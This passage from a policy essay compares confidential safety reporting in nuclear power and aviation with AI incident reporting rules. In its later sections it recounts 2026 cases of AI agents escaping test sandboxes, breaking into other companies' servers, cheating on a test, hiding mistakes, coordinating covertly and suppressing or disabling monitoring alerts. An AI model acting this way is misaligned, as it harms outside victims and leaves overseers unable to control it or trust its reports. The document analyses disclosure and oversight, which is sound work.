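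Each country rates its own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4 on its second day, then raised the rating to 5 and, a month after the accident, to 7. A rating gives people a rough idea of how worried to be, but it would not help an engineer at another plant check a pump.

### What the Freedom of Information Act covers

In the United States, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Two exemptions matter most for safety reports. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires the agency to withhold, which is how Congress protects aviation data. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, and the NRC has used it to withhold INPO's reports.

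The NRC's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* notes that the Act does not cover records held by private organisations. This affects INPO's evaluations of individual plants. The NRC's inspectors had to read them but could not keep them, so the NRC had no copy that anyone could request.

### The shield around aviation data

In the 1990s, airlines that analysed their flight recordings let FAA staff inspect the results but not take them away. They feared that any copy in a government office would be open to a FOIA request. Congress responded in 1996 with a statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, which the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* (1996) sets out. The FAA must withhold safety or security information that people provide voluntarily if it finds that:

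- disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information;
- the information helps the FAA to do its safety and security work; and
- withholding it is consistent with that work.

Under Part 193 of its regulations, the FAA must issue an order designating the information and explaining its findings before it can protect that information from disclosure.

About 34 people and organisations commented on the draft regulation, including three national newspapers and a press-freedom group. *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) records the main objections and the FAA's replies. One critic called it paternalistic to withhold information because the public might misinterpret it. The FAA agreed that the risk of misinterpretation was not in itself a reason to withhold information, but replied that the airlines feared it and would not share their data if the FAA ignored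 their concern. Others wanted reporting to be compulsory. The FAA answered that companies legally required to report tend to report "exactly what is required and nothing more". Some asked the FAA to always publish de-identified summaries, but it would not promise this because the airlines were nervous even about those.

Congress argued that the public would lose nothing because it had never had the data. That was true in 1996, but Congress overlooked what the public might have gained if the FAA had made some of the reporting compulsory.

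This protection has several exceptions. The FAA may release de-identified summaries to explain a change in its rules, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Will the FAA ever disclose information that is designated as protected*. It may also release protected information to correct a continuing danger, to carry out a criminal investigation or prosecution, or to comply with a law on threats to aviation. It may share the information with other agencies that need it for safety or security and promise in writing to protect it. If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA asks whoever supplied it, and releases it only if the FAA and the supplier both agree or a court orders the release.

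Part 193 protects the copy of a report that the FAA received through the programme, not the underlying facts. Suppose a mechanic's ASAP report reveals that an airline skipped an inspection. A journalist cannot get that report from the FAA. But if an FAA inspector independently finds the gap in the maintenance records, Part 193 does not protect that finding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?* makes this distinction explicitly.

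Congress added a second statute, 49 U.S.C. 44735, in 2012. It protects ASAP reports, flight data and the analyses that the FAA and industry make from them, without the need for an FAA order. In 2024 Congress extended it to information that a company submits for its safety management system, the formal process by which it finds and controls its own hazards. The protection applies even to "a system required by regulation". This goes further than the 1996 bargain, which offered secrecy in return for information that companies could have withheld. Secrecy may still make a company more candid in what it submits, but the company can no longer refuse to have the system.

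The second statute does not protect de-identified information, but someone has to remove the identities first, and FOIA does not generally require an agency to create a new record.

Also in 2024, Congress barred third parties from disclosing protected information they receive from the FAA, and gave the FAA 180 days to review and update Part 193. In June 2026, the regulation's provision on sharing information still covered only sharing with other government agencies.

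The FAA has also proposed protecting a national registry of safety problems from disclosure. Its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) covered early reports of hazards. The case for keeping these secret is fairly good, because they may well turn out to be wrong. But the proposal would also keep secret, indefinitely, whether a company had adopted a safety measure that the team recommended. The FAA argued that the measures are voluntary and that companies would be reluctant to share such information if it might become public. That may be true, but passengers would be unable to find out that an airline had turned down a recommended fix.

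### The fight over INPO's reports

In June 1982 Richard Udell of the Critical Mass Energy Project, a branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for 19 categories of documents for the group's annual study of reactor events and safety problems. The NRC's files included event reports from INPO, and in August it refused to release them. It wrote that INPO supplied the reports voluntarily and in confidence, and that releasing them would make such information harder to get in future. It enclosed a list of titles, such as "Missing Hinge Pin" and "Diesel Generator Fire Hazard", but Udell could not tell from these what had happened or where.

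The group asked for INPO reports again in 1984 and sued when the NRC refused. The case lasted eight years, largely because the NRC, as it conceded, could have compelled the plants to hand over the same reports. It had authority over INPO's members, though not over INPO itself.

At the time, courts applied a test from a 1974 case about companies that ran concessions in national parks. Commercial information was confidential if its release was likely either to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future, or to cause substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) describes how judges struggled to apply this to INPO:

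- **1986:** The trial judge ruled for the NRC. He thought that reports which INPO gave willingly would be more candid, accurate and timely than reports which the NRC extracted.
- **1987:** A panel of appeal judges reversed this. Since the NRC could compel production, publicity could not cut off its supply, and the remaining question was whether the reports would get worse.
- **1990:** The trial judge ruled for the NRC again, this time because release would harm the agency's efficiency and its cooperation with INPO.
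- **1991:** A second panel rejected that reasoning. It asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts.

The full appeals court then took over the case and set aside the 1991 decision. On 21 August 1992 it ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four, according to the Justice Department's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992).

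The court kept the 1974 test for information that the government requires, but created an easier one for information provided voluntarily. Under the easier test, an agency may withhold commercial or financial information if the provider does not usually make that kind of information public. The agency must prove that the provider usually keeps such information private, but does not have to show that release would harm anyone.

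This made the employees' testimony unnecessary. The majority considered it "a matter of common sense" that breaking a confidence would discourage people from volunteering information. It probably would discourage some of them, but the testimony might have shown how many, and whether they were concerned about disclosure of their own names, their plant's name or the technical details.

Critical Mass objected that agencies and companies could now conspire to keep information secret by agreeing that companies would volunteer what the agency could have demanded. It alleged that this had already happened, saying that the NRC had planned to greatly expand mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The majority did not decide whether this was true. It held that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information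 public.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. She argued that a company could now make a category of information confidential by withholding it for long enough to establish a custom. She added that INPO's reports, together with the NRC's response to them, would show the public how well the NRC was doing its job, which was FOIA's main purpose. She also cited a case in which a silicone breast implant manufacturer had voluntarily given regulators animal test results and consumer complaint surveys, and a court had ordered their release under the 1974 test. Under the new test, the manufacturer would have had a much better chance of keeping them secret, since companies do not customarily publish unfavourable findings about their own products.

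Ginsburg's argument about incentives was more persuasive than the majority's, although the majority was right that FOIA does not govern how an agency collects information. After 1992, an agency that chose voluntary reporting was often also choosing secrecy, and neither the agency nor the company had to justify the secrecy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the group's appeal in 1993.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

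The next major ruling arose from a request by the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, which asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received in food-stamp payments. The shops had to supply these figures, so even after 1992 the government would normally have had to show that release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm in order to withhold them.

The Supreme Court abolished that requirement by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy (SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). The Court did not decide whether information given without such an assurance can still be confidential.

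The distinction between voluntary and compulsory reports therefore matters much less than it did. A company that must report can now also claim confidentiality without proving that publication would hurt it. Licensee Event Reports remain public because the NRC routinely publishes them, so plants file them without expecting privacy. A regulator that wants its reports to be public should say so before it starts collecting them.

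INPO's reports remain confidential even when they are old. In August 2019 Robert Leyse, a member of the public, asked for some INPO documents that a reactor manufacturer had cited in 2008. The NRC consulted INPO, which objected to their release, and in December the NRC (2019) rejected Leyse's appeal. In its letter, the NRC did not discuss whether releasing an event report at least 11 years old could still harm INPO commercially.

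Security concerns can also close records that used to be public. From late 2004, the NRC withheld every document that plant owners sent it about fire protection and emergency planning, in case some could help a saboteur. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, learned of this only in July 2014. Lochbaum (2015) reports in *NRC Restores Public Access to Information* that the Union and four other groups asked the NRC to withhold only the sensitive details, and that the commissioners voted unanimously in June 2015 to restore access. By then the policy had lasted more than ten years, although the NRC and the industry had long since agreed on what was sensitive.

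### How reports come out anyway

A promise of confidentiality usually binds only the people who made it. After a serious accident, many others want the reports, and some have the power to demand them.

Accident investigators are the most likely to get confidential reports. The NTSB can examine reports that the FAA may not give the public. Anyone can request the NTSB's own records, but some are exempt, including voluntarily provided safety information. In the Potomac case, the NTSB published how many reports each organisation held, which was enough to show how much the FAA and the airlines could have known.

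Whether a lawsuit will make a report public is harder to predict. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The families' lawyers demanded documents from the airline, which withheld 23 from its ASAP programme, according to *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 1997). The judge recognised a qualified privilege for such material, which let the airline withhold it unless the need for it was strong enough.

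Another court reached a different result eleven years later. On 27 August 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The families' lawyers wanted Comair's ASAP reports to help argue that lax safety practices had contributed to the crash. Claims Journal (2008) reported that the FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union filed briefs warning that disclosing the reports could undermine confidential reporting.

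In February 2008 Judge Karl Forester upheld a magistrate's order to produce the reports. He declined to follow the Cali decision, partly because it came before the FAA issued Part 193, which expressly allows disclosure by court order. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) also describes an earlier ruling, about a crash at Belle Harbor, New York. That court found that ASAP did not qualify for the privilege that some courts give to a company's criticism of itself, because the review was not purely internal and the FAA did not hold the information in strict confidence. Having a regulator on the committee gives ASAP much of its credibility, but it weakened the airlines' claim to secrecy.

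Comair handed over the reports in March 2008. AINonline (2008) quoted a regional airlines' association as saying the ruling threatened the integrity of ASAP. The ruling required Comair to give the reports to the families' lawyers under a confidentiality order and did not open them to the public, so it was narrower than some of the coverage suggested.

ASAP survived the ruling. In January 2009, eleven months later, 73 airlines had 172 agreements. Some programmes lapsed around that time, but mainly because employees and managers disagreed about discipline. Pilots may care more about what their employer does with a report than about what a plaintiff's lawyer might do with it years later. But the ruling was a mild test of ASAP, since few airlines ever face such an order and most pilots may not have heard of this one.

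Prosecutors can use the criminal exception in Part 193, and a trial may then make the facts public. Legislators have also made information public. According to GAO, a House subcommittee complained in April 1990 that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for full power without reviewing certain INPO reports on its safety. The NRC replied that it did not need to read every INPO document, because plants had to report serious problems anyway. That August it nevertheless required its inspectors to read all of INPO's evaluations. Two members of Congress had asked GAO to investigate the relationship between the two organisations, and GAO then published its report in full. The subcommittee could improve the NRC's oversight without making INPO's reports public.

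Reports can also become public through whistleblowers, such as the two FAA inspectors in the Southwest case. Since 2000, a federal law has protected employees of airlines and their contractors from retaliation if they tell the government about safety violations. Part 193 contains no such protection, but the FAA said it could designate an employee's name as protected from disclosure.

The least orderly way for a report to become public is a leak, as happened with INPO's 2002 warning about priorities at nuclear plants. A leak may expose a real danger, but the leaker chooses what to reveal, and readers may be unable to check what is missing.

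### Would publicity stop the reports?

Operators argue that people will stop speaking frankly if outsiders can read what they say. INPO also told GAO in 1991 that publishing its evaluations would put it in the position of a regulator, when its role was to encourage and help plants to do better than the law requires. Public-interest groups reply that secrecy protects badly run plants from embarrassment and weak regulators from criticism.

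The NRC's public reports are a useful test of both arguments, because plants must send them even if they dislike the publicity. Plants filed 165 Licensee Event Reports in 2024, each with a description of what went wrong. A nuclear industry can evidently operate with a good deal of public information about its failures. But NRC inspectors work at every plant, and the NRC can fine a company that does not report, so we can learn little from this about whether people would keep sending voluntary reports.

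The number of reports partly supports the operators. In 2007 INPO said that its members were sending it more than 2,000 entries a year, over ten times the number of Licensee Event Reports in 2024. The years differ, and INPO's members are under pressure to contribute, but the confidential system collects many smaller events that the law does not require plants to report. The public reports also miss some serious events. One plant had not filed a report on one of the ten precursors of 2024, which NRC analysts found through an inspection.

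Publicity may also affect what a company writes. Several of the NRC's triggers require judgement, and a company that expects bad headlines has a reason to decide that an event does not qualify, or to describe its cause blandly. In 1982 Critical Mass asked the NRC for any studies of how reliable the stated causes in Licensee Event Reports were, which suggests that it had doubts about their quality.

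The industry's fear that people will misuse the information also has some basis. Critical Mass called its study of the 1980 reports *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Scoreboard 1980: 3,800+ Mishaps*. A total like that counts a trivial fault the same as a near disaster. However, the NRC uses the same type of report to calculate how close each event came to damaging a reactor core, and publishes the results. People who distrust the group's total can look at those calculations, which they couldn't do if the reports were secret.

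Neither public reports nor INPO's confidential reviews prevented the corrosion of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, which makes it the hardest case for both sides. But NRC documents later allowed outsiders to establish what the agency had known and how it decided to let the plant keep running until February. INPO's evaluations were confidential, so outsiders could not judge its performance in the same way. The public-interest groups are right that secrecy made it harder to hold INPO to account, even after the danger had passed.

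The operators' argument is strongest for individual employees' remarks and frank judgements of managers, which people could easily tone down. It is much weaker for a description of a faulty valve, and weaker still for whether the company has fixed the valve. INPO could test how much secrecy its members need by publishing its event reports after ten years, without the names of individuals. If plant staff kept talking to its analysts as freely as before, INPO could then shorten the delay to five years.

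## What AI developers must report, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often with little supervision.) California already required AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, but officials said the rule did not cover this one. Most of what the public knows about that year's AI incidents comes from companies that chose to publish, affected organisations, journalists and outside researchers.

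### What California requires

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the idea behind it: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks what they say. The law applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

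- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, or evaded control.
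- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the fourth kind can include a near miss, because the first three require actual harm. SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of even the world's most capable model's weights if nobody was hurt.

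Events during internal testing count if they meet the definition. The law does not limit the definition to models that customers can use, and the report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition. Suppose an agent escaped from a test and entered a hospital's network, and an engineer cut it off minutes before it would have disabled equipment that patients depended on. The patients were in imminent danger, but because nobody was hurt, neither deadline would apply unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

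The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer does not have to explain the cause, whereas an American nuclear plant must give the cause of each failure if it is known. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but this is optional.

These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. Developers with revenue above $500 million also send the office, normally every three months, confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

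The public will get less information. The office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's listing, Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. An engineer at another AI company would learn much less from a combined summary than a pilot learns from NASA's individual accounts, and because the reporting threshold is so high, there may be few incidents to summarise.

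### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not count

California said that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That conclusion is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident in the law's definition. The agents had entered another company's servers, and published accounts mention no deaths, injuries or damage approaching $1 billion.

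The fourth kind is less clear-cut. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the agents had gone to "extreme lengths" to get secret information that would let them cheat on a test. One could argue that a model that cheats on its developer's test is deceiving the developer. But the deception must also have served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and an agent can get past a barrier without misleading anyone. The event must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, which is a matter of opinion. Under this wording, OpenAI could have defended either reporting the event or not reporting it.

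Rules that rely on the company's judgement usually have this weakness, and SB 53 lists no simple event that must be reported whatever the company's judgement. Nuclear plants, for example, must call the regulator when the protection system shuts down a running reactor, however harmless the shutdown was.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have happened. This description omits the deception category but is probably a fair account of how the law works in practice.

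According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI itself asked the state to extend the law by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. In November, state-appointed experts recommended wider reporting (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)) and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

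### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, every frontier developer will have to report critical safety incidents, and the largest will also have to publish and follow a safety framework.

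An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined incidents by reference to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). An event like the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore probably fall below New York's threshold too. The main difference from California's law is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Wiley alert). The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and can write more detailed rules (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

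Both states decide who must report largely by how much computing power a company used to train its model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this criterion misses much of the danger from agents, which depends more on how independently they act, where people use them and what tools they have. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a computer worm. The original developer of such a model may never learn what people do with it, so Matias and Zhang also want reports from the companies that build on models and deploy them.

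The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition does not include near misses.

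The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, Article 73 requires developers to report a serious disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within 10 days and any other serious incident within 15 days. For the most powerful general-purpose models, Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models sets the companies that sign it the same deadlines as Article 73, plus a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

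The cybersecurity deadline means a signatory may have to report an intrusion in which nobody was hurt. It may help explain why OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face case, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. But the European rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Whether they cover a model still in testing is disputed, because the Act exempts some research and development.

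| Rule | Near misses | Internal testing | First report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Covered | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours for an incident that puts lives at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | New York's regulators |
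| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not covered | Disputed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Covered, voluntarily | Covered, voluntarily | No legal deadline | Centres at NIST and the NSA |

### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), so the guidance's full names for incidents and near-misses are "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss".

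According to a summary in the National Law Review, a *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. It does not have to harm anyone. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, it would probably be a control near-miss if engineers discovered that a supposedly sealed test environment had been connected to the internet all week, even if no agent had used the connection. SB 53 would not require a report in that case, because no model did anything.

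"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If an agent follows malicious instructions planted on a web page, the guidance treats it as instructed, so the event does not count as a control incident on that basis. This separates models that go beyond their task from models that an outsider has manipulated, two problems that engineers would fix differently. But a company may have to investigate before it knows which kind of event it has. Both kinds are intrusions from the victim's side, and TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot.

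The guidance contains ten practices, three of them about reporting. A developer that follows them will:

- notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to something else, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding;
- meet its legal reporting duties, including those to CISA and the police, and then voluntarily tell NIST's and the NSA's AI centres about control incidents and near-misses; and
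- share information with the public when and where it is required.

The voluntary reports are supposed to concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, which is harder to establish for an agent than for a pilot. NASA's analysts can telephone a pilot, who has good reason to be frank, but Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, have incentives to mislead investigators. The guidance therefore recommends keeping tamper-resistant logs of the agent's actions and reasoning, and having both humans and models from a different family check the key facts.

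The summary describes no protection for companies that report voluntarily, and notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which can keep an internal investigation out of court. The new definitions will probably also appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, according to the summary. A company's lawyers may therefore hesitate to let anyone call an event a "control near-miss" in writing.

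SB 53 offers one way for federal guidance to become binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but once it has chosen to, it breaks state law if it doesn't comply with the document. The October guidance might not qualify, because its reports to NIST and the NSA are voluntary.

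### What Washington and Brussels have asked for since

The White House has asked for more than the guidance does. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Within days, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on outside systems, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. According to MeriTalk, the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, told CNBC on 12 October that companies must notify the government when problems arise, and that officials would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. He said existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws could help hold companies to account.

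At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for developers to notify the government. In early November, Hoefer (2026) wrote in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the government was still building the reporting system. He added that the task force was interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards), a wider range than the guidance covers. Until the process defines what triggers a report and sets a deadline, each company decides what to report and from what point to count "immediately".

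By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered such tests. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The outcome could settle whether developers must report incidents that occur before a model goes on sale.

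### Five incidents and when people learned of them

A dash in the table means that the accounts cited here give no date or name.

| Incident | Event | Detected | Those affected told | Authorities told | Made public | First disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring | — | — | — | Early September | Reuters |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | — | — | — | About September | — |
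| An Anthropic model submits forms to a live State Department website | May and August | — | By October | By October | October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | July, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself | EU authorities, — | July | Hugging Face or OpenAI |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | Early October | October | Anthropic |

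OpenAI announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hugging Face also announced that it had detected an intrusion, but KTVU's account doesn't give the date, so it doesn't show which company announced first.

The wiki case shows most clearly what voluntary disclosure can miss. Reuters reported in September that some OpenAI officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported (The Standard (2026), carrying a Reuters story). The second is a poor reason not to disclose, because a repeat of a known problem shows that the problem persists and possibly that the first fix did not work. At Las Vegas in the 1970s, a second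 pilot's report of the same hazard allowed NASA to see a pattern.

The submissions to the State Department did little damage. Anthropic had told a model to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The incident falls well outside SB 53's definition, but Hoefer thinks it looks like a control incident under the federal guidance. A near-miss scheme should collect reports of events like this, because the same mistake could have been serious on a different website.

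The Philadelphia police complained about the delay, which Hoefer puts at roughly two months. According to TechRadar, the false tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic told the police within about two weeks of discovering it. Even if the tip had been reportable in California, Anthropic could still have met the state's 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay by more than two months, compared with the few days that a 48-hour deadline would have saved.

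Victims can also lose evidence when developers notify them late. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Organisations typically keep the relevant security logs for about 90 days, so a victim that learns of an intrusion on day 84 has less than a week to save its own record of what the agent did. After that, it has to rely on the developer's account.

The table is not a fair sample of what went wrong in 2026, because it contains only incidents that became public, and companies or journalists had reasons for choosing them. In each of the five cases, an agent affected something outside the company. Events that stayed inside a laboratory are much less likely to appear, even though some may have been closer to causing serious harm.

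### What companies choose to publish

After Reuters reported the wiki case, OpenAI said it would develop criteria for disclosing unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach. On 16 September it published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing *misalignment*, meaning AI behaviour that goes against what its developers or users intended. At the same time, it published six reports about cases dating back as far as October 2025. The cases included models hiding mistakes from users, leaving instructions for future versions of themselves, and using websites to pass information to one another.

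Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to disclose it publicly. The company says it designed the process so that it can publish sooner, even before it can fully explain the behaviour. A separate category covers more complex investigations that involve other organisations, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face case would have been in that category.

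The staff channel resembles a nuclear plant's condition reports, since people can raise a concern without proving that it was dangerous. It differs from an airline's ASAP committee because no regulator or union takes part in the decision. An employee who thinks the teams have wrongly kept a case private must use another channel. SB 53 protects some AI employees who report dangers, but the experts recommended extending it to contractors and former employees, which suggests that the protection is narrow.

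OpenAI warned that its six reports were neither a full account of known cases nor a guide to how often misalignment happens. Other counts differ enormously:

- The TechRadar article says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and that its author's own tally is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.
- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).
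- OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitors or other safeguards, mostly during internal testing, Mother Jones reported, citing Axios. Most were not public, and none of those was known to have caused tangible harm.

These figures probably describe the same kind of behaviour, counted at different levels of seriousness. The largest number is not necessarily alarming, because companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, but it shows how much they filter out before anyone outside sees a report. NASA's staff also leave most reports out of their public database, but they do not work for the airlines that the reports describe.

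Voluntary disclosure also has risks for the company. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. As part of his evidence, he cited OpenAI's own report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research report a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

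An AI company's lawyers could conclude that publishing less is safer, although Bonta also complained of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", and the Hugging Face intrusion would have been hard to hide because the victim had detected it. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its disclosure framework as evidence of good faith. If the court gives OpenAI no credit for disclosing, other companies may become more cautious about reporting incidents that nobody else has noticed, which are the ones regulators are least able to discover.

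### Outside evaluators and their right to publish

Some outsiders now see incidents before the companies have decided what to publish. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

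In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator's right to publish matters more than access alone. INPO's teams have extensive access to nuclear plants, but their evaluations stay private. A company would find it harder to keep a serious incident secret if an evaluator could publish without its approval. The agreed scope and redactions still limit what the evaluator can publish. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing detail unless someone independent checks it.

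A government evaluator has less need of the company's permission to publish. In October the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of a July test in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute ran the test, so it was also reporting on its own safeguards.

Private evaluators depend on AI companies for access. METR can publish what it finds, but the companies decide whether to renew its access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The NRC's resident inspectors, by contrast, do not need a plant's permission to inspect it.

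## Designing a confidential reporting scheme for AI

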